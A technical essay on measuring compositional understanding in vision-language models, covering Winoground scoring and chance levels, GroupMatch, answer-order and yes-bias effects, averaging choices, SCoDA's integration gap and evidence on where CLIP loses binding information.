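| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | *a* | *b* |
| Image 2 | *c* | *d* |

The true pairs are *a* and *d*. Thrush and colleagues defined three measures, each of which is the percentage of groups that meet a condition:

- Text score: *a* > *b* and *d* > *c* (each image gets its own caption)
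- Image score: *a* > *c* and *d* > *b* (each caption gets its own image)
- Group score: all four of these inequalities hold

Random scores meet the text condition in 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of groups, and the image condition in 25% too. A group is correct exactly when *a* and *d* are the two highest of the four scores. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders, so chance for the group score is 4/24 = 16.7%. Multiplying the two 25% rates would give 6.25%, which is wrong because the text and image comparisons use the same four scores and are not independent.

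In 2022, CLIP had a text score of 30.75%, an image score of 10.5% and a group score of 8.0%. The best results among the 19 model versions that Thrush and colleagues tested were 38.0% for text, 20.5% for images and 14.5% for groups, each from a different model. Every version therefore scored below chance on images and groups.

### Why a model can score below chance

A model can do worse than random scores if it tends to favour one caption or one image regardless of the pairing. Three quantities separate these tendencies from what the model gets right:

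*m* = ½ [(*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)]

*p* = ½ [(*a* + *c*) − (*b* + *d*)]

*q* = ½ [(*a* + *b*) − (*c* + *d*)]

Here *m* is how much higher the true pairings score on average than the false ones, *p* is how much higher caption 1 scores on average than caption 2, and *q* is how much higher image 1 scores on average than image 2. It follows that *a* − *b* = *m* + *p* and *d* − *c* = *m* − *p*, so the group passes the text condition only if *m* is larger than the size of *p*. Likewise, it passes the image condition only if *m* is larger than the size of *q*, and the group condition only if *m* is larger than both.

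CLIP's results on What's Up, a benchmark of simple spatial relations between two objects, show how much a preference for some prepositions can lower the group score. *CompoSET* reports that CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right caption for 92.2% of the pictures where "on" was correct, but only 22.3% where "under" was correct. Across six prepositions it was right 51.2% of the time, which looks like guessing. But its group score was 1.2%, far below the 16.7% that random scores would give.

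The same quantities may explain why models have higher text scores on some benchmarks and higher image scores on others. CLIP's text score is much higher than its image score on Winoground, but all 22 contrastive models had higher image scores than text scores on *CompoSET*. The two photographs in a Winoground example usually differ in many ways, which can make *q* large, while the two images in a *CompoSET* example are almost identical.

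A group score slightly below the chance level of 16.7% could be bad luck, so it needs a margin of error. The best contrastive model on *CompoSET* scored 13.9%, with a 95% interval of 13.0% to 14.9% if the results are treated as independent. But each scene appears in about 22 pairs, so a difficult scene can affect all of them. Resampling whole scenes widened the models' intervals by 27% to 71% and raised the best model's upper limit to 15.5%, which is still below chance.

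### GroupMatch and a case where the measures disagree

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argued that the group score underestimates models. They proposed GroupMatch, which compares the two possible ways of pairing the whole group and counts it as correct if

*a* + *d* > *b* + *c*

This is the same as *m* > 0, so scoring one caption or image higher overall has no effect. Random scores favour each of the two pairings equally often, so chance is 1/2. For larger groups with *k* images and *k* captions, Zhu and colleagues proved that chance is (*k* − 1)! / (2*k* − 1)! for the group score and 1/*k*! for GroupMatch. With three of each, these are 1/60 and 1/6.

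Suppose image 1 scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 with the other, while image 2 scores 0.34 with its own and 0.35 with the other:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Image 2 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The model scores caption 1 higher for both images, so it fails the text condition. It also scores image 2 higher for both captions, so it fails the image condition and therefore the group score. But the true pairs sum to 0.64 and the crossed pairs to 0.63, so the group passes under GroupMatch. Here *m* is 0.005, while the preference for caption 1 is 0.015 and the preference for image 2 is 0.055.

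Any group that passes the text or the image condition also passes under GroupMatch, because adding that condition's two inequalities gives *a* + *d* > *b* + *c*. A model's GroupMatch score is therefore at least as high as both its text score and its image score.

### What Test-Time Matching found, corrected for chance

Zhu and colleagues report that changing the measure raised scores on Winoground. SigLIP-B16, a contrastive model from the family that preceded SigLIP 2, went from 10.25% to 67%, and GPT-4.1, which they scored with VQAScore, went from 69.75% to 91.38%.

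Part of each rise comes from the easier guessing level. A simple correction puts chance at 0% and a perfect result at 100%:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

For SigLIP-B16 under GroupMatch, this gives (0.67 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 34%. The table shows both measures on Winoground before and after correction.

| Model | Group score | Corrected | GroupMatch | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
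| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | −11% | 60.00% | 20% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | −8% | 67.00% | 34% |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00% | −4% | 69.50% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 64% | 91.38% | 83% |

The correction removes about a quarter of SigLIP-B16's 57-point gain. The remaining gain is evidence that the group score misses information about the right pairing that the model's scores contain. CLIP's 60% is clearly above 50%, since 400 groups give a margin of error of about 5 points.

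The correction is most useful for comparing tests with different guessing levels. For example, a score of 73% on a two-caption test becomes 46%, and a text score of 46% on Winoground becomes only 28%. A corrected score of 34% doesn't mean that the model understands 34% of the groups. That would be true only if the model always got some groups right and guessed at random on the others, and the negative values in the table show that models don't behave that way.

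Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first result above human performance on Winoground. However, the human figure they use, 85.5%, is a group score. People's GroupMatch result must be at least as high as the share of groups in which they passed the text or the image condition. The published human scores are enough to calculate that share:

89.5% + 88.5% − 85.5% = 92.5%

Measured the same way, people are therefore slightly ahead of GPT-4.1, although the difference is within the margin of error.

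### The objection that GroupMatch gives away too much

GroupMatch relies on each caption belonging to exactly one of the two images, which someone using the model normally can't assume. A search for "a girl in white facing a man in black" may match fifty photographs in a collection or none. In the worked case above, a user who asked which caption fits image 2 would get the wrong answer, regardless of how the summed scores compare.

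GroupMatch tests whether a model's scores contain any usable information about the pairing, while the text and image scores test whether it can choose correctly for one image or one caption at a time, which is closer to how people use the model. On tests with one image per item, such as SugarCrepe, GroupMatch is the same as ordinary accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues partly addressed the objection by hiding which images and captions belonged to the same group. They matched all of Winoground's images with all of its captions at once, choosing the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. SigLIP-B16 scored 44.38%, whereas a random assignment would get about one image in 800 right. The method still relies on every caption having exactly one image, and it also rewards ordinary recognition because most of the 800 captions describe completely different things.

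GroupMatch has another weakness that the older measures don't share, which is that it depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Suppose a generative model gives "Yes" these probabilities:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Image 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The true pairs add up to 0.92 and the crossed pairs to 0.85, so the group passes. If the tester adds logarithms instead, the comparison is equivalent to 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 against 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.040, and the same group fails. Taking logarithms never changes a text, image or group score, but it can change a GroupMatch result, so the tester should state which numbers were added.

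### Training on the unlabelled test set

Zhu and colleagues also use GroupMatch to train models during the test. Once a model has chosen a pairing for a group, further training on that pairing can make all four comparisons agree with it, which raises the group score to the level of the GroupMatch score. The training can also make the comparisons agree with a wrong pairing, so the rise shows only that a model can memorise its own decisions. Zhu and colleagues instead take it as evidence that the group score underestimates models' ability.

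Their full method, Test-Time Matching, goes further:

1. The model chooses the better pairing in every group. The gap between the two totals serves as a measure of confidence.
2. The method keeps only the most confident choices, typically 15% to 30% of the groups.
3. The model trains on those choices as if they were correct.
4. The procedure repeats with a lower threshold each time, until it covers more than 90% of the groups.

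After ten rounds, SigLIP-B16's score on Winoground had risen from 67% to 72.5%, or about 22 more correct groups. Both figures use GroupMatch, so the gain can't come from changing the measure. Accuracy also rose on tests with one image per item, with a relative gain of up to 85.7% on What's Up. The model's confident choices were evidently right often enough to improve its other choices.

These results don't show that the original model already had the ability, or that the trained model would do better on new images, because the training and scoring used the same groups. A tester could check for improvement on new images by training on half of the groups and scoring the other half.

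The method uses no labels in training, but its settings depend partly on them. Zhu and colleagues sometimes chose a starting threshold outside their usual range because it performed better, which they could know only by checking the answers. A result obtained this way belongs in a separate column from those of models that never trained on the test data.

### Ranking two captions or judging each one

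All the measures so far compare scores with each other. Hendricks and Nematzadeh rejected this approach for SVO-Probes. If a model gives a matching pair 0.91 and a mismatched pair 0.90, the ranking is correct, but the model has still given a false description a very high score. They therefore counted any score of 0.5 or more as "match" and anything lower as "no match", which makes this model's answer for the mismatched pair an error.

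Judging each pair separately reveals yes-bias, a tendency to accept descriptions whether or not they are true. In one study, the base model accepted 93.8% of the matching pairs in SVO-Probes but rejected only 34.8% of the mismatched ones. On FOIL, where one noun is wrong, it accepted 99.0% of the true captions and rejected 11.8% of the false ones. The two FOIL figures average 55.4%, while always answering "yes" would give 50%. Publishing both figures is better than publishing only the average, because a model that rejects almost everything could also average 55%.

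A yes/no result depends on where the tester puts the cutoff. A model that scores true captions at about 0.45 and false ones at about 0.10 separates them well, yet a cutoff of 0.5 rejects all of them, including the true ones. CLIP's cosine similarity has no natural cutoff, so a tester would have to choose one using other items. An alternative is to calculate how often a random true image-caption pair from anywhere in the benchmark outscores a random false one. This needs no cutoff, and chance is 50%. Unlike ranking within an item, it requires scores to be comparable across images.

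The better choice depends on the model's intended use. Image search mainly needs a good ranking. A program that removes badly captioned pictures from training data has to accept or reject each one, so a model with a strong yes-bias would be of little use even if it ranked every pair correctly.

### Answer formats and ties

A generative model may return a probability, choose between two options or answer "yes" or "no". The table shows the scores that different ways of guessing would get on groups of two images and two captions, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

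| Way of guessing | Text score | Image score | Group score | GroupMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four random scores | 25% | 25% | 16.7% | 50% |
| Four random choices between two options | 25% | 25% | 6.25% | Not defined |
| Four random answers of "yes" or "no" | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 31.25% |
| "Yes" to everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When a model picks randomly between options, its choices are independent, so the chance level for the group score is 6.25%. With "yes" and "no" answers, the text, image and group scores are the same, because each requires "yes" to both matching pairs and "no" to both mismatched ones.

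Published results don't always use the chance level that matches how the models were scored. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, gives 6.3% as chance for Winoground's group score, but the models there produce a graded score for every pair, for which chance is 16.7%. The generative models tested on *CompoSET* instead answered four separate questions with two options each. Random choices would give them a group score of 6.25% or less, depending on how the tester combines repeated questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash (12.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.0%) scored above that level, although below the 16.7% that applies to the contrastive models.

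The last two rows of the table depend on how the tester treats ties. Winoground's formulas require one score to be strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. Ties are common when a model answers only "yes" or "no", but rare when it returns scores with many decimal places. Giving half credit for a tie in a two-way comparison has the same effect, on average, as breaking the tie at random. It would raise the GroupMatch figures in both rows to 50%.

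The software can also settle ties without the tester noticing. Functions that find the highest value in a list often return the first of any tied values. If the file always lists the true caption first, a model that gives both captions the same score will then appear to be right every time.

### Option order and wording

Models that choose between lettered options often favour one position. In *MLLMCLIP*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested generative models on SugarCrepe by asking which caption, "A" or "B", correctly describes the image. They asked every question twice, swapping the captions the second time. The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA-1.6, an open model from 2024, on four of the seven types.

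| Type | Right caption is A | Right caption is B |
|---|---|---|
| Replace object | 99.3% | 93.8% |
| Replace relation | 95.8% | 67.6% |
| Swap objects | 89.4% | 69.4% |
| Add attribute | 93.1% | 50.0% |
| Average of all seven types | 95.6% | 74.3% |

The order of the captions affects the gap between error types as well as the average score. Relations would look only 3.5 points harder than objects if the right caption were always A, but 26 points harder if it were always B. This would be expected if the model defaults to one letter mainly when its confidence is low.

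A model may favor either the first or the second option. Qwen3.5-4B, a newer open model, scored 91.9% when the right caption was A and 98.3% when it was B. Choosing between two images from *CompoSET*, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 76.5% of the time when the correct image came first and 30.0% when it came second.

Kim and colleagues averaged accuracy over the two answer orders, which gives 50% to a model that always answers "A". A stricter rule counts an item as correct only if the model is right in both orders. LLaVA-1.6 averaged 85.0% but would score between 70% and 74% under the stricter rule.

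The rest of the prompt also affects the score. When Bhattacharya added a list of the caption's relations to the question, LLaVA-1.5-7B's group score on Winoground fell from 27.5% to 20.3%. Testers should therefore publish the full prompt and try several versions on other items before starting the test. Choosing the version that scores best on the test itself overstates the model's ability.

Some testers measure how likely the model is to write each caption instead of asking it questions. On a sample from *CompoSET*, Qwen2-VL-7B had a text score of 36.5% with this method but an image score of 0.5%. Some images make both captions more likely (a large *q* in the terms above), which lowers the image score. The group score, also 0.5%, is therefore weak evidence of what the model can recognise. Caption length also affects results. BLIP-2's accuracy on SugarCrepe was about 11 points higher when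 caption likelihoods were not normalised by the number of tokens.

### Averaging across types

The unweighted average of CLIP ViT-B/32's seven SugarCrepe accuracies is 73.1%. Weighting each accuracy by its number of items gives 76.6%, because the two largest types, added and replaced objects, make up almost half of the benchmark and CLIP does fairly well on both. Averaging first within replacing, swapping and adding, and then across the three, gives 71.9%.

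The choice can change which model comes out ahead. *The Gate Always Closes* (2026) reports SugarCrepe results for a generative model scored by the likelihood of each caption:

| Type | Items | CLIP ViT-B/32, cosine | Generative model, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace object | 1,652 | 90.9% | 80.2% |
| Replace attribute | 788 | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Replace relation | 1,406 | 69.2% | 75.0% |
| Swap objects | 246 | 61.4% | 77.6% |
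| Swap attributes | 666 | 64.0% | 85.3% |
| Add object | 2,062 | 77.2% | 47.0% |
| Add attribute | 692 | 68.8% | 73.6% |
| Average over types | | 73.1% | 73.7% |
| Average over items | | 76.6% | 69.5% |

The generative model scores slightly higher when every type counts equally, but 7 points lower when every item counts equally. Neither average describes the difference well, because the generative model is much better at swaps, which test binding, but fails on added objects. That failure may be due to how its scoring method treats longer captions.

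Averaging over types is usually better for measuring compositional understanding, since the number of items in each type mostly reflects how easily the makers could produce them. But it is noisier, because the 246 swapped-object items count as much as the 2,062 added-object items, and a few lucky answers in the smaller set have a larger effect. A table should name the averaging method and include the separate scores, so that readers can calculate the other average.

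### Winoground scores in 2026

Results on Winoground now range from chance to well above it, depending mostly on the kind of model. The table lists each model's scoring method and scores.

| Model | Scoring method | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, tested in 2022 | Cosine | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M, tested in 2026 | Cosine | Not reported | Not reported | 15.2% |
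| GPT-4.1, tested in 2025 | VQAScore | Not reported | Not reported | 69.75% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, tested in 2026 | Probability of "yes" (see below) | 74.5% | 72.0% | 62.8% |
| The same model with a list of relations | Probability of "yes" (see below) | 76.0% | 72.0% | 66.0% |

*CompoSET* reports SigLIP 2's group score with a 95% interval of 12.1% to 19.1%, so this contrastive model is still indistinguishable from random scoring on that measure four years after the first tests.

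Bhattacharya tested Qwen3-VL, an open generative model. For the last row, a program extracts the relations from the caption, the model marks which are relevant to the picture, and a second question uses only the marked relations. This solved 13 more of the 400 groups. The paper describes the score as a cosine similarity in one place and as the probability of "yes" in another. The second seems more likely because the procedure ends with a yes/no question.

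GPT-4.1 scores higher than Qwen3-VL, although it is older. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 because, when they ran their tests in September 2025, GPT-5 did not return the probabilities that VQAScore needs. The strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better than any in the table, but testers can't always score them with the same method.

### SugarCrepe scores in 2026

Small generative models now come close to human accuracy on SugarCrepe. The table shows results that Kim and colleagues published in August 2026. The first three models chose between A and B, and their scores are averaged over both orders. The fourth, a version of Qwen3-VL that its developers trained to produce vectors for search, was scored by similarity.

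| Type | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | InternVL3.5-4B | Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace object | 98.8% | 98.5% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| Replace attribute | 96.5% | 96.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Replace relation | 93.7% | 94.7% | 92.7% | 81.4% |
| Swap objects | 93.3% | 91.6% | 89.6% | 69.4% |
| Swap attributes | 97.3% | 97.4% | 96.8% | 84.5% |
| Add object | 97.7% | 96.9% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
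| Add attribute | 95.4% | 90.3% | 91.0% | 84.1% |
| Average over types | 96.1% | 95.1% | 93.8% | 86.0% |

Replaced relations and swapped objects are still among the hardest types for the generative models, but the gaps are much smaller than they were for CLIP. Scores are now so close to the maximum that SugarCrepe can no longer clearly separate good generative models. The A-or-B format may also help these models, because they see both captions at once and can use the wording clues that gave blind baselines high scores.

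Kim and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that training a generative model to produce vectors weakens its compositional understanding. In their closest comparison, Qwen3-VL-2B averaged 94.5% and its embedding version, which is the same size, averaged 83.0%. The gap was largest for swapped attributes, at 95.7% and 75.1%. But the scoring method changed along with the training. The original model compared the two captions directly, while the embedding version scored each caption separately. Scoring the original model with VQAScore, one caption at a time, would show how much of the 11.5-point gap remains when neither model can compare the captions.

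## Telling a failure to recognise a part from a failure to combine parts

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a girl in white facing a man in black and scores "a girl in white behind a man in black" above the correct caption. This counts as a relation error, but it could have several causes. The model may have failed to detect the girl. It may have detected both people but been unable to distinguish "facing" from "behind". Or it may be able to distinguish those words in a short caption, but not in one that also mentions two colours. Sharper images might fix the first problem, and more examples of spatial relations might fix the second, but neither would fix the third.

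### The same replacement in a short statement and a full caption

SCoDA, which Gandhi and colleagues released in September 2026, tests every word twice, once in a short statement and once in a full caption. Its captions, like CREPE's, come from random walks through scene graphs. GPT-4o-mini then makes the wording more fluent. Each caption has 2 to 12 parts, and each part is one object, attribute or relation.

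Each part also gets a short statement. For an object this is "There is a sofa in the image", for an attribute "There is a dark brown sofa", and for a relation "The sofa is in the living room". A program then makes the same replacement, such as "chair" for "sofa", in the short statement and the full caption. The model has to score the true version above the false one each time. The set has about 24,600 full captions and 152,200 short statements.

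For a caption *c* with *N* parts, let *d*ᵢ be the short statement about part *i*, and let *c*′ᵢ and *d*′ᵢ be the versions with that part replaced. The two scores are

*S*short(*c*) = (number of parts with *s*(*I*, *d*ᵢ) > *s*(*I*, *d*′ᵢ)) / *N*

*S*full(*c*) = (number of parts with *s*(*I*, *c*) > *s*(*I*, *c*′ᵢ)) / *N*

Recognition is the average of *S*short over all captions. The integration gap is the share of recognition that disappears in full captions:

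Δ = 1 − (average *S*full) / (average *S*short)

Take the invented caption "a girl in white and a man", which has three parts, with these similarity scores:

| Replacement | Short statement, true and false | Full caption, true and false |
|---|---|---|
| "girl" becomes "horse" | 0.27, 0.19 | 0.31, 0.25 |
| "white" becomes "green" | 0.28, 0.26 | 0.31, 0.32 |
| "man" becomes "dog" | 0.26, 0.20 | 0.31, 0.27 |

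The model gets all three short statements right but only two of the three full captions, so the gap for this caption is 1 − (2/3) / 1 = 33%. It recognises that the girl wears white, but mentioning the man in the same sentence is enough to make it get the comparison wrong.

### Results for 15 models

The table gives averages over captions with objects and attributes, with objects and relations, and with all three. The full-caption scores and the last column are calculated from the published recognition scores and gaps. The six models listed below CLIP are versions of it that researchers trained further to improve composition, and Long-CLIP is a version for longer captions.

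| Model | SugarCrepe | Short statements (recognition) | Full captions | Gap | Gap after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 81.0% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 2.28% | 8.1% |
| NegCLIP | 85.0% | 72.8% | 70.6% | 3.02% | 9.6% |
| CE-CLIP | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.9% | 3.72% | 12.0% |
| FSC-CLIP | 85.7% | 70.8% | 70.0% | 1.14% | 3.9% |
| CLIC | 84.0% | 70.8% | 71.3% | −0.75% | −2.6% |
| CLIP-CAE | 82.7% | 72.0% | 71.5% | 0.60% | 2.0% |
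| MACCO | 84.7% | 70.8% | 70.5% | 0.43% | 1.5% |
| Long-CLIP-B | 84.8% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 1.60% | 5.3% |
| PE-CLIP | 88.2% | 75.7% | 76.5% | −1.02% | −3.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 84.4% | 74.2% | 72.1% | 2.86% | 8.8% |
| BLIP | 92.9% | 80.7% | 80.2% | 0.70% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.7% | 89.8% | 89.7% | 0.18% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 94.3% | 90.4% | 89.0% | 1.55% | 3.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 1.71% | 3.9% |
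| Gemma3-12B | 91.3% | 86.1% | 84.6% | 1.75% | 4.2% |

On these items, CLIP already makes most of its errors on the short statements. It gets 30.5% of those statements wrong, and the full captions add less than two points to the error rate. Qwen3-VL-8B recognises far more, and its gap of 0.18% is not measurably different from zero (95% interval −0.20% to 0.55%).

The published gap understates the loss because it divides by a recognition score that includes lucky guesses. CLIP scores 19.5 points above the 50% guessing rate on recognition and 17.9 points above it on full captions. The 1.6-point drop is 8.1% of CLIP's above-chance recognition score, about three and a half times the published figure. The correction also changes how models compare. CLIP and Gemma3-12B have similar published gaps, at 2.28% and 1.75%, but CLIP's corrected loss is almost twice Gemma3-12B's.

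CE-CLIP gained more on SugarCrepe than any other version of CLIP, but the gap between its scores on short statements and full captions widened from 2.28% to 3.72%. Its full-caption score rose by about two points and its short-statement score by three, so the ratio of the first to the second fell. A tester who saw only the gap could mistake this for a decline on full captions.

Two models, CLIC and PE-CLIP, have negative gaps, so the rest of the caption helped them on average, though only in captions with few parts. For most contrastive models, recognition stayed about the same as captions grew, while full-caption accuracy fell. The generative models and Long-CLIP lost little on either measure. CLIP's gap was larger for captions with objects and relations (3.64%) than for those with objects and attributes (1.09%).

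### What a small gap leaves open

A model can have a small gap and still be bad at binding, because SCoDA only replaces words. A bag-of-words model can detect that nothing in the picture is green whether the caption is short or long, so it could have no gap at all and still perform at chance when two colours are swapped. CLIP's small gap is therefore compatible with its poor results on Winoground.

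The short statements also require some composition. To accept "The girl is facing the man", a model has to find both people and work out whether the girl is facing the man. If the full caption contains only the girl, the man and this relation, it is practically the same as the short statement, so comparing the two can't show a gap.

Finally, the gap is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many individual answers changed. Out of 1,000 comparisons, CLIP gets about 695 right with short statements and 679 with full captions. The full captions could have turned 16 right answers wrong and corrected none, or turned 150 wrong and corrected 134. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting individual questions. The model answers each question directly, and in separate calls it extracts the necessary facts from the image and solves the problem.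 A wrong direct answer is an extraction failure if the model got the facts wrong, and a solving failure if it got the facts right but the solution wrong. If it got both steps right separately, the error is a composition failure.

When there are only two options, sorting items this way needs its own correction for lucky picks. A model that can answer 39% of the items and picks at random on the rest would score 69.5%, the same as CLIP. If its random picks were independent, it would get the short statement right and the full caption wrong on about 61% / 4 = 15% of items, even if it had no trouble combining parts.

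Testers can use a language model to split an existing benchmark's captions into short statements, but some splits will be faulty. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) reports a hand check of 100 sentences split by three language models. Depending on the model, 88 to 96 of the splits kept the meaning and left nothing out. If a split left out part of a caption, no short statement would test that part, so errors on it would go unexplained.

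### Which parts make a long caption harder

Gandhi and colleagues also wanted to know whether the kind of part added to a caption matters. For this they used SCoDA's questions with four wrong captions each. Within a question, all the wrong captions change the same type of part. For each type, they fitted a linear regression:

accuracy = *α* + *β*ₒ *n*ₒ + *β*ₐ *n*ₐ + *β*ᵣ *n*ᵣ + *ε*

The counts *n*ₒ, *n*ₐ and *n*ᵣ are the numbers of objects, attributes and relations in the caption. Each *β* estimates how many points accuracy changes when the caption has one more part of the corresponding type and the other two counts stay the same. The table shows the estimates for captions that contain all three types.

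| Model | Type changed in the wrong captions | One more object | One more attribute | One more relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Object | −3.3 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Attribute | −1.2 | −4.8 | +0.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Relation | −0.2 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Object | −1.6 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Attribute | +0.4 | −5.4 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Relation | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

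Accuracy on one type of part falls mainly as the caption gains more parts of that type, an effect called self-load. All 105 self-load estimates across the 15 models are negative, and 96 are statistically significant. The pattern is clear for objects and attributes but weaker for relations, where 9 of the 30 estimates could be due to chance. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on relations fell more when objects were added to the caption than when relations were.

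Attributes remain hard for generative models. Going from one attribute to four would lower Qwen3-VL-8B's score on attribute questions by about 16 points, if the effect is linear.

A regression on observed counts can't prove that extra parts cause the errors. The random walk favours large, common and well-connected objects, so the parts that only long captions include may be harder to see. The estimates also mix the effect of another attribute with the effect of the words it takes to mention it. The researchers added a term for word count, but it covers only the portion of word count that the three counts don't explain, so by construction it leaves the estimates unchanged.

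The question design alone could produce self-load. If a caption has one attribute, all four wrong captions have to change that attribute. If it has four, the wrong captions may each change a different one. A model might recognise any given attribute 80% of the time and reject every replacement for an attribute it has recognised. Ignoring lucky guesses, it would solve 80% of the questions that test one attribute but only about 41% (0.8⁴) of those that test four. Adding objects would make no difference, because the model would still face the same attribute replacements.

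This may explain much of the drop for generative models, whose scores fell little with longer captions when each comparison changed a single part. A cleaner test would make the same replacement in captions of increasing length. SCoDA's data would allow this, because its captions for an image grow by one part at a time.

*Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, an earlier version of the project, also found self-load, but it reported that parts of other types mostly helped. It used a different set of models and did not balance the captions against text-only systems. In the September version, parts of other types generally have weak effects that vary in sign, so self-load is the more reliable finding.

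### Where a contrastive model loses the arrangement

A contrastive model must encode the whole caption in one vector. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, tested how much of the caption's information the vector keeps by trying to reconstruct the caption from it. They trained the language model T5-large to do this with captions from the web, then gave it vectors for 18,100 new descriptions, many of them odd enough to be hard to guess, such as "a crab lifting a rhino".

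Of the descriptions without numbers or negation, T5 rebuilt 13.2% exactly from the vectors of CLIP ViT-B/32 and 28.5% from those of the larger ViT-L/14. It rebuilt 92.9% from the vectors of an encoder trained for this purpose, so the use of a single vector does not explain CLIP's low scores. Averaged over four contrastive models, T5 rebuilt 34% of descriptions such as "a cat and a dog", where word order matters little, but 15.8% of those where it matters more.

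Kamath and colleagues then compared these results with CLIP's choices on 600 pairs of COCO photographs, where the two captions in each pair differ in one word. The table shows the results for ViT-L/14, and its first column of figures comes from the text-only descriptions of the same kind.

| What differs | Descriptions rebuilt exactly | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 81.8% | 85% | 65% |
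| Verb with one participant | 71.6% | 89% | 84% |
| Verb with two participants | 37.2% | 63% | 46% |
| "Before" or "after" an action | 26.8% | 30% | 7% |
| One object on the left or right | 28.5% | 15% | 4% |
| One object left or right of another | 4.4% | 8% | 4% |

When T5 failed to rebuild at least one of a pair's captions, CLIP failed the text condition in 83% of cases and the image condition in 96%. When T5 rebuilt both captions, CLIP still failed the text condition in 47% of cases and the image condition in 59%. A text vector that preserves the caption's meaning therefore seems necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" may be slightly too strong, because T5 can also fail when the vector contains the information, for example by writing "a dog chasing a cat" because that is the more common sentence.

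In SCoDA, Gandhi and colleagues measured how far CLIP's vector for a caption moves when one attribute in it changes. Each further attribute in the caption shrank this distance by 9.9% of its starting value, and each further object shrank it by 6.2%. When an object was replaced instead, each further object shrank the distance by 6.8% and each further attribute by 3.2%. The comparison avoids two of the regression's problems by holding the number of words constant and averaging over the wrong captions, but it doesn't show that the smaller distances cause the errors.

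Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trace the fault to how CLIP matches images with captions. They trained linear classifiers to read the colour of a named shape from CLIP's vectors for scenes with two coloured shapes. With eight colours to choose from, the classifiers were right for 96% of the images and 100% of the captions, including combinations of colour and shape that they had not seen in training. Yet CLIP chose the true caption over one with swapped colours in only 58% of cases.

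Those classifiers should be compared with a higher baseline than the guessing rate of about 12%. The researchers also trained encoders to detect colours without linking them to shapes, and classifiers using these encoders' vectors still reached 66% for images and 85% for captions. Classifiers using CLIP's vectors do better, so those vectors contain some information about which colour belongs to which shape, but the margin for captions is only 15 points.

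A stronger argument is that a small repair works. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders alone and multiplied the text vector by a learned matrix *A* before comparing it with the image vector:

*s*(*I*, *c*) = *u* · (*A* *v*)

Accuracy on the swapped colours rose from 58% to 95%. With a matrix trained on COCO captions, CLIP's accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps rose from 62% to 74%. A matrix can rearrange the information in a vector but can't add facts about a particular caption, so CLIP's text vectors must already have contained the information required for these gains.

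The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Choosing one of eight colours for a known shape requires much less information than rebuilding a whole sentence. The text vector may retain colours but lose spatial relations. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Wray and colleagues, 2025) suggests such a loss for "left" and "right", which CLIP represents almost identically. Even then, a suitable classifier might be able to distinguish vectors that are close together.

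In a related experiment, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) changed how a contrastive model compares image and caption, but left the model itself unchanged. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, they cut each image into overlapping crops and split each caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog". They matched every phrase, and the full caption, to its best crop and used the average similarity as the score. The test used computer-drawn scenes in which two objects swap a property. The figures are group scores, for which random scoring gives 16.7%.

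| Model and method | Colour | Material | Size | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, whole image | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| CLIP, crops and phrases | 76.5% | 15.7% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| SigLIP 2 Giant, whole image | 6.0% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| SigLIP 2 Giant, crops and phrases | 96.2% | 91.7% | 18.1% | 19.7% |

For colour, CLIP evidently recognises the parts but fails to combine them. This contrasts with its small gap on SCoDA, as one would expect, because these items swap properties instead of replacing them. Cropping to one object also removes the need for binding, since only one thing in the crop can be black. Cropping doesn't help with size, probably because "small" only means something next to a larger object. It also enlarges the object, so some of the gain may come from a clearer view.

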